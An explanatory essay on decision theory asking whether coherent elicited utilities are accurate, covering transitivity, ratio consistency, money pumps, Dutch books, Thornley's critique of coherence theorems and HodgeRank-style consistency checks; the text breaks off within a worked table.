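# Does coherence make elicited utilities accurate? Transitivity, ratio consistency and Dutch-book tests

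## What is elicited, and how coherence differs from accuracy

Utility elicitation means asking people what they prefer, or how many times better they think one thing is than another, and turning their answers into numbers. The result is a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. Health economists use elicitation to compare treatments, firms use it to predict what customers will buy, and grant-makers use it to divide a budget between causes. Researchers now ask language models the same kinds of questions.

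Answers are coherent if they agree with one another under rules such as transitivity, which requires someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water to also prefer tea to water. An elicited utility is accurate if it is close to its target utility, the value it ought to match. Coherence is much easier to check than accuracy, because researchers can compare the answers with each other but usually have no list of correct values to compare them with. Whether checking coherence can replace checking accuracy depends on what the questions measure and what the target is.

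### Three ways of asking

The simplest method offers two options and records which one the person picks. If she can rank every pair in a finite list, and her rankings contain no loops, then some set of numbers will reproduce her order. These numbers are ordinal, meaning they represent only the order, so 1, 2, 3 works as well as 1, 2, 300. That makes them inadequate for decisions under risk, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. Four options have ordinal utilities 0, 2, 4 and 5. A coin flip between the 2 and the 4 averages 3, which is better than the 2.5 from a coin flip between the 0 and the 5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the options in the same order, but the second gamble now averages 5 and is better than the first.

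Choices involving gambles reveal more about people's preferences. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed asking what chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, is worth as much as a sure middling one. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, Bangkok's is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. This calculation assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

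The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4, still three quarters of the way up. In general, a function u′ = a·u + b, with a positive, carries the same information about gambles as u does, because it multiplies both sides of every comparison by a and adds b to both. But the ratios change. Bangkok has 75 per cent of Cardiff's utility on the first scale and 80 per cent on the second, so utilities from gambles can't show how many times better Cardiff is than Bangkok. They don't permit comparisons between people either, since one traveller may love Cardiff while another with the same indifference point merely dislikes it less than the other two cities.

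In a ratio judgement, a person says how many times as valuable one outcome is as another. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (Moss, 2022) recommends these judgements as more concrete than asking for the value of a thing outright. They require a stronger assumption, however, which is that the scale has a zero, an outcome worth nothing. Multiplying all the values by a positive constant preserves their ratios, but adding a constant changes them. Adding 10 to values of 50 and 1, for example, reduces their ratio from 50 to about 5.5. Ratio judgements also fail when some items are worse than nothing. If the values are to serve as utilities for gambles, someone who says that A is worth 50 times B should be indifferent between B for certain and a 1 in 50 chance of A (with nothing otherwise), though she may never have considered that gamble.

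### The Utility Function Extractor

*Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* describes a small web application that Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute built in 2021 to become less confused about the value of research. It uses the ratio method in its simplest form. Users see two items and answer the question "How much more valuable is the first option compared to the second one?" They decide for themselves what "value" means. A user might answer that Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, is worth about 50 times as much as *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Daniel Kahneman's popular book on judgement. Sempere takes this to mean that the user would be indifferent between one such paper and about 50 such books.

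It then picks the next pair by merge sort, a standard procedure that orders short lists and merges them by repeatedly comparing their first remaining items. 15 items form 105 pairs, but a merge sort needs to compare at most 45 of them. After sorting, the program gives one reference item the value 1 and multiplies ratios along the chains of comparisons that connect it to every other item. Different chains can give different values for the same item. Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, gives an example in which three chains make an item worth 60, 20 and 25 times the reference. The program reports their geometric mean, the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, which is about 31.

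The resulting list is therefore clean even when the comparisons behind it are inconsistent. In one run that Sempere shows, one item was judged to be worth about 50 forum comments and a second item 100 times as much as the first. This implies that the second is worth 5,000 comments, but the direct comparison gave 1,000. An earlier run on the same items gave fairly different ratios that were more consistent with one another. Sempere concluded that users should repeat the exercise at different times to find out how noisy their answers are.

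In the 2022 study, six researchers from effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good per unit of money or effort, each spent one to two hours using the tool on 15 documents. Misha Yagudin's indirect comparisons implied that one document was worth 400 times another, but he put the ratio at 33 when he compared them directly. Gavin Leech took particular care to be consistent and mostly was, although the ratio for one of his pairs was 10 or 50,000, depending on which comparisons were used to calculate it. Despite this care, his scale still differed greatly from his colleagues', with values spanning 12.6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), compared with 5.1 for Fin Moorhouse and an average of 7.6. Sempere had hoped that the pooled values would be a good guess at a "ground truth", but he was more sceptical after the study.

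### The coherence tests

Transitivity is the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Our traveller, who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, would break it by picking Amsterdam over Cardiff. Users of the extractor cannot break it, because merge sort skips any comparison that could complete such a loop. The absence of loops in its output is therefore no evidence that a user's preferences are transitive.

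Multiplicative consistency is stricter than transitivity. It requires that the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C equal the ratio of A to C. If a user says that A is worth twice as much as B, and B ten times as much as C, then she must also say that A is worth 20 times as much as C. If she says 100 times instead, her answers violate multiplicative consistency but are still transitive, because they rank A above B, B above C, and A above C.

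A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it started with and less money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000. The academic prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to the full professorship, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the full professorship to the associate professorship. A dean who charges $20 per swap can return the academic to the original contract after three swaps, $60 poorer. Gustafsson finds this simple version unconvincing because a candidate who foresees all the offers can stop after the first swap, so he develops stronger versions.

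A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. A money pump does the same with trades. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's short supplement *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its negation also to degree 0.51. This person will pay 51 cents for a bet on each, $1.02 in total, and exactly one bet will pay out $1. According to the encyclopedia's main entry, also titled *Dutch Book Arguments*, Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief that leave a person open to this "incoherent". The test concerns probabilities, not how good the prizes are, although anyone who uses utilities to choose between gambles needs sound probabilities too.

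### Hammond's distinction

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond gave the internal and external standards for judgement their usual names, coherence and correspondence. According to *The uses and abuses of the coherence – correspondence distinction* (Polonioli, 2015), he defined coherence as "the consistency of the elements of the person's judgment", and correspondence as the fit between a judgement and the empirical fact it is about. Someone who judges one tree to be 20 feet tall, another to be 10, and the first to be twice the height of the second is coherent, but their judgements are inaccurate if the trees actually measure 30 and 12 feet.

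Hammond used the terms "coherence" and "correspondence" to describe a division in research on judgement. Research on heuristics and biases tested coherence, for example by checking whether people rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone, whereas Egon Brunswik's earlier work had tested correspondence, or how accurately judgements match their objects. Later writers broadened coherence to include agreement with a formal model such as Bayes' theorem, and correspondence to include speed, economy of effort and evolutionary fitness. Polonioli thinks this broadening has done more harm than good, and would replace the terms with a contrast between following rules and achieving goals.

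Hammond's distinction is hard to apply to utilities because, while trees have heights, it is less obvious that preferences have anything to correspond to. Polonioli quotes the biologist Jeffrey Stevens, who writes that "preferences, however, have no correspondence criteria". On this view, one can ask whether a person's preferences are transitive, but not whether they are true. Polonioli grants that empirical accuracy does not apply to preferences, but answers that other outside standards might. For example, an animal's preference in mates can serve its fitness or fail to. I think a simpler answer is available, in principle, for elicited utilities. An elicited utility is a record of someone's preference, and the record can be wrong about that preference even if the preference itself is neither true nor false.

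### Accurate to what?

Whether an elicited utility is accurate depends on what it is meant to measure. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, describe a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one that works normally and one that gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them, and any method of elicitation will give the two toasters equal utility. His indifference is coherent, and the equal utilities predict his future choices exactly, but they are badly wrong as a measure of his experienced welfare and also wrong about what he would want if he knew the facts.

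Future choices are the easiest of these targets to observe. *Preferences as fairness judgments* (2024) sets out a strictly behaviourist reading, on which a value function is a regularity that predicts behaviour, much as a formula in physics predicts the path of a falling leaf. A fitness app developer can use it to predict which features will sell without claiming that buyers will be better off. According to *Debiasing or regularisation?* (2022), economists once generally assumed that people's preferences were complete, consistent and independent of irrelevant context, and that choices revealed them, so choices also measured welfare. Behavioural research then found systematic patterns in choice that violate consistency and depend on context, and that could not plausibly be signs of welfare.

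Experienced welfare is the pleasure or pain an outcome brings. Kahneman and colleagues call it experienced utility, and separate it from decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. The two can differ even in people with healthy memories. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of them. This added discomfort, but for many it was less painful than what had gone before. The patients given the extra minute remembered the whole procedure as less bad than the other half did. Asking patients afterwards how bad it was therefore does not elicit the sum of what they felt. Kahneman and colleagues apply their measure only where a separate value judgement has made experience the relevant standard, and do not claim that pleasure and pain are all that matters.

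Considered preferences are those a person would have after thorough deliberation, in a calm mood, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. They are an appealing target largely because they exclude the effects of slips and ignorance. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) observes that there seems to be no easy way to infer someone's considered preferences from her actual preferences and circumstances.

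Moral value differs from all of these because it need not be a fact about the respondent. Sempere suggested using the extractor to obtain moral weights for GiveWell, an organisation that compares charities. A donor who consults such weights presumably wants to know how much good a programme does, and a respondent could report her considered preferences faithfully and still be mistaken about that. Respondents also need to know which quantity they are estimating. Some of the six researchers in the 2022 study were unsure what "value" meant, and Sempere decided that in future everyone should estimate the same thing, whether that was a document's total value, the difference it made compared with not existing, or its share of the credit for a joint result. Part of their disagreement may have come from interpreting "value" differently, which no check on the consistency of one person's answers could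 have detected.

### If the questions create the preference

All this assumes that people have preferences before anyone asks about them. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) argues that people often form their preferences when asked. Slovic illustrates this with three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic takes the third umpire's view of preferences, at least for complex or unfamiliar options.

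Experiments show that people's order of preference changes with how they are asked. In a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered two bets, each worth 9 chips on average. The safer bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Of those who chose the safer bet, 87 per cent then set a higher selling price on the riskier one. A later experiment by Amos Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman examined the causes of such reversals and found that only 10 per cent involved intransitive choices. In the other 90 per cent, choosing and pricing gave different orders of preference, so a test for intransitivity among the choices alone would not have detected the problem.

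*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025) treats reversals as a clear bias, because one option cannot be both better and worse than another on the same dimension. If there is a fact about which option is better, this argument must be right, and at least one of the elicitation methods is inaccurate. Slovic is more careful, pointing out that saying people overprice the risky bet relative to their choices does not imply that the choices show what they truly prefer. Perhaps neither the prices nor the choices do. He quotes with approval the proposal that those who elicit values should work as architects, "not as archaeologists", and build a defensible expression of value by a transparent and logical process.

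Accuracy still has some meaning on this view. An elicited utility can predict, well or badly, what the person will choose next month or how she will answer the question in another form. It can also be more or less faithful to the reasons she gave while deciding. Some targets do not depend on her having had a preference at all. The toaster hurts whether or not its owner has formed a view of it, and a research paper has its effects either way. Linch Zhang, one of Sempere's six, commented that he had very little intuition about the impact of research unless he had thought about it deeply. He may well have constructed his numbers on the spot, but they were estimates of something outside him and could be wrong.

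Calibration and validation both involve comparing the answers with something outside them. Calibration is agreement between the size of stated values or probabilities and an outside measure, as when it rains on 70 per cent of the days to which a forecaster gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. The word can also mean adjusting the stated numbers to produce this agreement. Validation means testing an elicited utility against evidence that was not used to build it, such as choices the person makes a month later.

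## What the theorems about transitivity and Dutch books establish

The results that writers cite most often in favour of coherence are von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about preferences between lotteries and the Dutch-book theorem about probabilities. Both are sound, but a person can meet every condition in both and still report values that are badly wrong. The theorems therefore don't remove the need for calibration and validation, which require outside evidence that is often expensive and sometimes unobtainable.

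### The representation theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, from 1944, concerns an agent who compares lotteries. A sure thing counts as a lottery with a single prize. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: the rule already described, extended to cover indifference as well as preference.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some chance of C, with A otherwise, that the agent likes exactly as much as B.
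- Independence: an agent who likes B at least as much as A also likes a chance of B at least as much as the same chance of A, provided the rest of the lottery is the same.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

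Completeness and Transitivity let us rank the outcomes. To turn this ranking into numbers, we give the worst outcome 0 and the best 1. Continuity ensures that each outcome in between is exactly as good as a lottery with some chance of the best outcome and the worst otherwise. That chance becomes the outcome's utility, like the 3/4 for Bangkok in the traveller's case. Independence then lets us replace every prize in a complicated lottery with its equivalent chance of the best outcome, so we can compare two lotteries by their total chances of the best outcome.

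Conversely, suppose an agent has a list of numbers and ranks lotteries by their averages. Of any two averages, one is at least as high as the other, so her preferences are complete, and they are transitive because "at least as high as" is transitive. A number between two others is some weighted average of them, which gives Continuity. Mixing both lotteries with the same third one shrinks the gap between their averages without reversing it, which gives Independence. This reasoning holds for any list of numbers.

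The axioms therefore exclude no assignment of values to outcomes. If a researcher reversed the traveller's utilities by mistake, recording Amsterdam as 1, Bangkok as 1/4 and Cardiff as 0, the implied preferences would still satisfy all four axioms. Yet they would rank Amsterdam, the city she likes least, above the other two.

The axioms do exclude certain combinations of answers about gambles. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) adapts the best-known case, a problem that the economist Maurice Allais posed in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. But the second choice is the first with a coin toss beforehand to decide whether one gets to play, so Independence requires the same answer to both. If we set the utility of nothing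 at 0 and of $1 million at 1, the first answer implies that the extra $4 million adds less than 1/9 to utility, and the second implies that it adds more than 1/9.

Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, shows how someone with these preferences can lose money. Before the coin toss, she will pay a penny to switch from the $1 million gamble to the $5 million one. If the coin then lets her play, she will pay another penny to switch back. She can become coherent either by taking the million in both cases or by gambling in both. The axioms don't determine which she should choose, because that depends on how much she values the money. Yudkowsky advises picturing what the extra $4 million would do for one's life and judging whether it is worth a ninth of what the first million would do.

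### Three pizza toppings

Yudkowsky's example of intransitivity is a diner who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Like the academic in the dean's office, she will trade in a circle and end up with the slice of mushroom pizza she started with and one penny less.

One of Gustafsson's stronger versions, the Upfront Money Pump, works even on people who plan ahead. Suppose the diner has an onion slice and knows that she will get up to three offers, which end if she accepts either of the first two. First, she can pay a penny to keep her slice. If she refuses, she can swap it for pineapple. If she refuses again, she can swap it for mushrooms or keep it for free. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would choose mushrooms over onions. Refusing pineapple therefore means getting mushrooms, and she prefers pineapple to mushrooms, so she would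 accept the pineapple. This means that if she refuses to pay the penny, she will end up with pineapple. She prefers onions to pineapple even at the cost of a penny, so she pays for a slice she could have kept for free. If adding a penny to the cost of every option never changes her preferences, a longer series of offers can make her pay over a million dollars.

Any transitive ranking protects her from this, even one that differs from her true order. Suppose her true order is onions, then pineapple, then mushrooms. Three questions about pairs, with two possible answers each, allow eight patterns of answers.

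| Reported preferences | Transitive? | Pairs correct, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Onions, pineapple, mushrooms | Yes | 3 |
| Onions, mushrooms, pineapple | Yes | 2 |
| Pineapple, onions, mushrooms | Yes | 2 |
| Pineapple, mushrooms, onions | Yes | 1 |
| Mushrooms, onions, pineapple | Yes | 1 |
| Mushrooms, pineapple, onions | Yes | 0 |
| Cycle: onions over pineapple over mushrooms over onions | No | 2 |
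| Cycle: onions over mushrooms over pineapple over onions | No | 1 |

Six of the eight patterns are transitive, and five of those six are wrong. (Allowing ties would raise the number of transitive orderings to thirteen.) The first cycle is closer to the truth than three of the transitive rankings are.

Suppose a friend orders for her, using the ranking with no correct pairs. The friend starts with an onion slice, pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, and pays another penny to swap that for mushrooms. Every swap moves up the reported ranking, so no series of swaps can return to its starting point, and this is not a money pump. But the diner has lost two pennies and has the slice she likes least. The diner with circular preferences lost one penny and ended up with the slice she started with.

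### Dutch books in the desert

The Dutch-book theorem is about the prices at which someone will bet. A person's betting quotient for rain is 0.3 if she is willing to buy or sell, for 30 cents, a bet that pays $1 if it rains. The axioms of probability require such numbers to lie between 0 and 1, to equal 1 for anything certain, and to add up for events that can't both happen. According to the theorem, if her betting quotients break these axioms, some set of bets at her own prices guarantees her a loss.

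For example, suppose she prices one horse's victory at 20 cents, another's at 30 cents, and a win by either of them at 40 cents. A bookmaker sells her the two single bets for 50 cents and buys the combined bet from her for 40. If either horse wins, she collects $1 and pays out $1, and if neither wins, no bet pays out, so she loses 10 cents in every case.

Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955. If a bettor's betting quotients obey the probability axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. Each bet has an expected value of zero by her own probabilities, so any finite collection of them does too. A collection that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value.

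The converse matters more for accuracy, because it shows that coherent probabilities protect a bettor from a sure loss even when they are inaccurate. Suppose a woman lives in a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, but each morning she gives rain a 90 per cent chance and no rain a 10 per cent chance. A bookmaker sells her x bets that pay a dollar if it rains, at 90 cents each, and y bets that pay a dollar if it doesn't, at 10 cents each. (A negative number means that he buys.) If it rains, she gains 0.1(x − y) dollars. If it doesn't, she gains 0.9(y − x) dollars. These amounts have opposite signs unless both are zero, so he can't guarantee himself a profit.

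The bookmaker can still take the woman's money by selling her one bet on rain every day. Over a hundred days she pays $90 and collects $1. Her neighbour gives rain a 2 per cent chance and no rain a 99 per cent chance, which add up to 101 per cent. The bookmaker can sell him both bets for $1.01 each day and pay back $1 whatever the weather. After a hundred days, the neighbour has lost $1 through his incoherent probabilities, far less than the $89 the woman has lost with coherent ones.

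Ramsey separated these two faults in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", which also mentions the Dutch-book idea in passing. He placed the laws of probability in the "logic of consistency", which covers whether a person's degrees of belief fit together, much as formal logic covers whether a conclusion follows from premises that may be false. The "logic of truth" covers whether a person's ways of forming beliefs serve him well. In Ramsey's example, someone sees a yellow toadstool and wonders whether it is unwholesome. His best degree of belief is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. The woman in the desert satisfies the logic of consistency, but by Ramsey's rule for toadstools she should put the chance of rain at 1 per cent.

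Coherence sometimes requires odds that a person's evidence does not support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch books describes a person who must give odds on a logical truth without knowing whether it is true. With no evidence either way, 50 per cent seems reasonable, but the probability axioms require 100 per cent for a logical truth and 0 for a logical falsehood. Anyone who knows the answer can bet against her and be certain to win. To be coherent, she would have to choose the correct extreme, although her evidence supports neither.

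The threat of a sure loss is also weaker than it sounds, because a person with incoherent betting prices can refuse to bet and may never meet a clever bookmaker. The philosopher Alan Hájek points out that the same prices would guarantee her a gain if she took the other side of every bet, which he calls a "Czech Book".

### From bets to utilities

A Dutch book tests probabilities, whatever the prizes are. Yudkowsky makes the bets in apples because readers may object that losing a dollar can hurt more than winning one helps. He assumes only that the bettor prefers more apples to fewer. He takes this preference as given, and the argument supports a conclusion about her probabilities but not about how much apples are worth.

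Probabilities affect an elicited utility when the questions involve gambles. Suppose our traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a ticket that takes her to Cardiff if it rains tomorrow and to Amsterdam if it doesn't. If she thinks rain is 90 per cent likely, Bangkok's utility is 0.9, but a researcher who assumes she thinks it is 50 per cent likely will record 0.5.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem removes the need for that assumption. If her preferences over a rich enough set of bets satisfy his axioms, they determine both her probabilities and, up to the choice of zero and unit, her utilities. One axiom is that knowing which event has occurred doesn't change her ranking of the prizes, so it fails if she prefers Cardiff only when it is dry. Even when all the axioms hold, Savage's method recovers only her opinion about the rain, which may be wrong, and her own valuation of the cities.

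Some philosophers doubt that bets can show even that much about belief. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, observes that Dutch-book arguments and arguments from representation theorems both rely on a connection between beliefs and preferences, and that it isn't clear preferences have any place in assessing beliefs. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) rejects both Dutch-book and money-pump arguments on the ground that it is a mistake to fault beliefs or preferences for the choices they lead to. If these critics are right, incoherence is weaker evidence of a fault than defenders of these arguments think, and coherence is no better evidence of accuracy than before.

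### Whether agents have to be coherent

Yudkowsky's case for coherence is that incoherent agents waste things they care about. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy does better in some respect and worse in none. In his example, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, so her strategy is dominated by not trading, which would have left her with three more apples and the same number of oranges. No single exchange rate between apples and oranges is consistent with all three trades.

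He makes the same argument about Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend, who wants only to save as many lives as possible. Robert's options include a $1 million liver transplant that will save one child and a $100,000 dialysis machine that will save three people. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could save more people by moving money from the first to the second. He avoids this kind of waste only if his choices fit a consistent price per life, leaving aside options too large for his budget.

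Robert might instead count one ten-year-old's life as worth five seventy-year-olds' lives. That weighting can also be coherent, and so can its opposite, because coherence only requires him to apply his weights consistently. Even Yudkowsky, a strong defender of coherence, doesn't present it as a test of whether someone's values are right. He writes, "The coherence theorem says nothing about which things to value more than others".

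Critics deny that agents have to be coherent to avoid waste. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, examined the theorems that writers on AI cite when they argue that advanced systems will act as if they maximised expected utility. The argument needs a theorem stating that any agent who can't be described in this way is liable to pursue dominated strategies, and Thornley found none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's don't concern dominated strategies. The Dutch-book theorem restricts degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky regards as the real argument for expected utility, does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they rest on premises that one can reasonably deny, and Gustafsson's arguments for the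 three axioms other than Completeness all assume Completeness.

Thornley doubts the completeness axiom most. Suppose a woman has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two $10 pots would make her prefer that pot. But she may still prefer neither after the dollar is added, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. She can still pick one if she has to, so her choice doesn't show that her preferences are complete.

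Her preferences also allow a money pump, but they don't force her into it. She might trade the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, since in each trade she doesn't prefer what she gives up to what she gets. Thornley proposes that she never choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg, she will then refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. If her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming, this policy protects her from every money pump of this kind and never requires her to act against a preference.

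Gustafsson would object that her choice should depend only on the options still open to her, so the egg she gave up is irrelevant. He needs this principle to argue that incomplete preferences are irrational. Thornley answers that the dispute about AI concerns what capable agents will do, and an agent with a memory could easily follow the policy.

Several readers of Thornley's post also objected to its title, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is clearly a theorem about coherence in some sense. One added that consistent valuations take a lot of effort and shortcuts may take less. They have a point about the title, but it doesn't supply the missing theorem. Charlie Steiner raised a more substantial objection, that an agent who sticks to its past choices will eventually look, from the outside, as if it had complete preferences. This may be true, but the complete ranking the agent appears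 to have would depend on which offers came first, which is a problem for anyone trying to elicit its preferences. A researcher could observe perfectly coherent choices even though a different order of questions would have produced a different, equally coherent set.

### Coherent targets and incomplete ones

If the target utility obeys a rule and the answers break it, at least one answer is wrong. The violation alone doesn't establish which answers are wrong or by how much. Answers that obey the rule can still be wrong, as in the pizza ranking that got every pair wrong.

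Whether the target obeys the rules depends on what it is. The philosopher John Broome argues that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than". If so, moral value is transitive, and any cycle in a respondent's moral weights contains a mistake. Others, including Larry Temkin, think different features can matter in different comparisons. Speed might stand out when we compare cars A and B, safety when we compare B and C, and beauty when we compare A and C. It is then unclear why the three verdicts should form a ranking. Broome replies that if the comparison changes how someone sees a car, the description of the option should include that change, and transitivity will hold between the options as more fully described.

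If elicited utilities are meant to predict a person's future choices, those choices may themselves be cyclic. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so prefers less sugar in both cases. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. Gustafsson thinks these preferences are irrational, but that doesn't matter to a café owner who only wants to predict her orders. Any utility function gets at least one of the three pairs wrong, while a record of her answers gets all three right.

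Incomplete preferences cause a similar problem. Suppose the woman with the wedding album would prefer the egg if it came with more than $5,000, would prefer the album if choosing the egg cost her more than $5,000, and has no preference in between. A utility function has to set the album equal to the egg plus or minus some exact amount, so it implies a strict preference she doesn't have for every other amount in that $10,000 range. Her answers were consistent before the researcher asked for a number, and completing them with one makes them less accurate.

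The same could easily happen with the moral weights that charities use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that people may be unable to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that a person's preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that she could fill in the gaps without breaking any of the other rules. There are usually many ways to do this, and each gives a coherent utility function that would pass every test described here. A researcher who wants to record the gaps can keep the whole set of functions, and conclude that the person prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher.

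## Which errors a consistency check can detect

Any error in a set of ratio judgements can be split algebraically into a part that makes the answers inconsistent and a part that changes one consistent set of values into another. A consistency check can detect only the first part, so consistent answers can still be wrong.

### Ratios as points in space

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In base 10, the logarithm of 10 is 1, that of 100 is 2 and that of 1,000 is 3. If y(A,B) is the logarithm of the ratio of A to B, multiplicative consistency becomes

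y(A,C) = y(A,B) + y(B,C).

If A is worth 10 times as much as B, and B is worth 100 times as much as C, then A must be worth 1,000 times as much as C.

Three items give three ratio judgements, so we can plot a respondent's answers as a point in three-dimensional space, using the logarithm of each ratio as a coordinate. The points that satisfy the consistency equation form a plane. With n items there are n(n−1)/2 judgements, so the space has 6 dimensions for four items and 45 for ten, but the consistent points form a subspace with only n−1 dimensions. Koczkodaj and Orłowski (2015), in *An Algorithm for the Optimal Consistent Approximation to a Pairwise Comparisons Matrix*, infer this from the fact that every consistent table of ratios comes from a list of n values that is unique up to multiplication by a constant. Fixing one item's value at 1 leaves n−1 values to choose.

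Suppose the target utilities are consistent, so that their point lies in the subspace. The respondent's error is the arrow from that point to the point for her answers. We can break this arrow into a step within the subspace and a step at right angles to it. A researcher who has only the answers can calculate the length of the second step, which is their distance from the subspace, but not the length of the first, because all points in the subspace are equally consistent.

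### HodgeRank

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, used this split to rank items from many people's ratings, such as Netflix users' ratings of films. Their method, now known as HodgeRank, treats items as points and each comparison as a flow between two points. Part of the flow could come from differences between scores in a single list. The rest runs in circles, and no list of scores could produce it. For three items, they measure the circular part by the "curl", y(A,B) + y(B,C) + y(C,A), which is zero if the three answers agree.

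If a respondent has compared every pair, testing all the triangles will detect any inconsistency. If some pairs are missing, longer loops can be inconsistent even when every triangle passes. Suppose she compares A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but never A with C or B with D. Her answers contain no triangles, yet the four ratios around the loop may not multiply to 1. Sempere's extractor skips most pairs, so a check of its data needs to include longer loops too.

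Jiang and colleagues call the size of the circular part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. If the circular part is small, one list of scores accounts for most of what the voters said. Its size is a reasonable test of how well the ranking summarises the votes, but it doesn't show whether the voters are right about the films. A large circular part also doesn't show that any voter made a mistake, because majorities can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a even when every voter is consistent.

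Koczkodaj and Orłowski make the stronger claim that the inconsistency of an expert's table can measure "the validity of the knowledge". Whether they are right depends on what causes the errors.

### Random errors

The claim is best supported when errors are random. Suppose each logarithm contains an independent error with mean zero and variance σ². The error in any direction of the space is a weighted sum of these errors, with weights whose squares add up to 1, so its variance is also σ². Random error is therefore equally large, on average, in every direction, and its expected squared length in any subspace is σ² times the dimension of that subspace.

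For n items, the whole space has n(n−1)/2 dimensions and the consistent subspace has n−1, or 2/n of the total. A consistency check therefore misses 2/n of the squared error on average and can detect the remaining (n−2)/n. The detectable share is a third for three items, half for four and 80 per cent for ten.

These figures assume that the respondent compares every pair. If she gives only m answers, and they link all the items, the detectable share is 1 − (n−1)/m. For Sempere's 15 documents, the share is 87 per cent if she compares all 105 pairs, and about 69 per cent if she makes the 45 comparisons that merge sort needs at most. The second figure ignores the fact that earlier answers in merge sort determine which pairs come next.

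If errors are random, consistency is evidence of accuracy. A researcher can estimate σ² from the inconsistency, then use σ² to estimate the hidden error. For ten items, the expected hidden error is a quarter of the expected detectable error, so answers that fit together closely are probably also close to the target. But this inference fails if the errors are related to one another.

### What repair removes

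Least-squares repair replaces a respondent's answers with the nearest consistent set, which is their orthogonal projection onto the subspace of consistent answers. If the target is consistent, then by Pythagoras's theorem the total squared error before repair is the square of the hidden part plus the square of the detectable part. Repair removes exactly the detectable part and leaves the hidden part unchanged, so it never increases the total squared error.

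The calculation is easy for a complete table. Jiang and colleagues show that each item's score is the average of the logarithms of its ratios to every item, including itself. This is equivalent to using the geometric mean of the item's row of ratios. *On Orthogonal Projections on the Space of Consistent Pairwise Comparisons Matrices* (2020) describes this as the dominant method of approximating inconsistent tables.

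When errors are random, repairing a complete table of ten items removes 80 per cent of the squared error on average, because each item's score combines many separate judgements whose errors partly cancel.

### Two respondents

Suppose four items have true values A = 1, B = 10, C = 100 and D = 1,000, and two people, Nora and Omar, estimate the ratio of values for each of the six pairs. Nora reports the square root of every true ratio. Omar reports the true ratio for five pairs but says that D is worth only 30 times A.

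| Ratio | True value | Nora | Omar | Omar after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to A | 10 | 3.16 | 10 | 4.16 |
| C to B | 10 | 3.16 | 10 | 10 |
| D to C | 10 | 3.16 | 10 | 4.16 |
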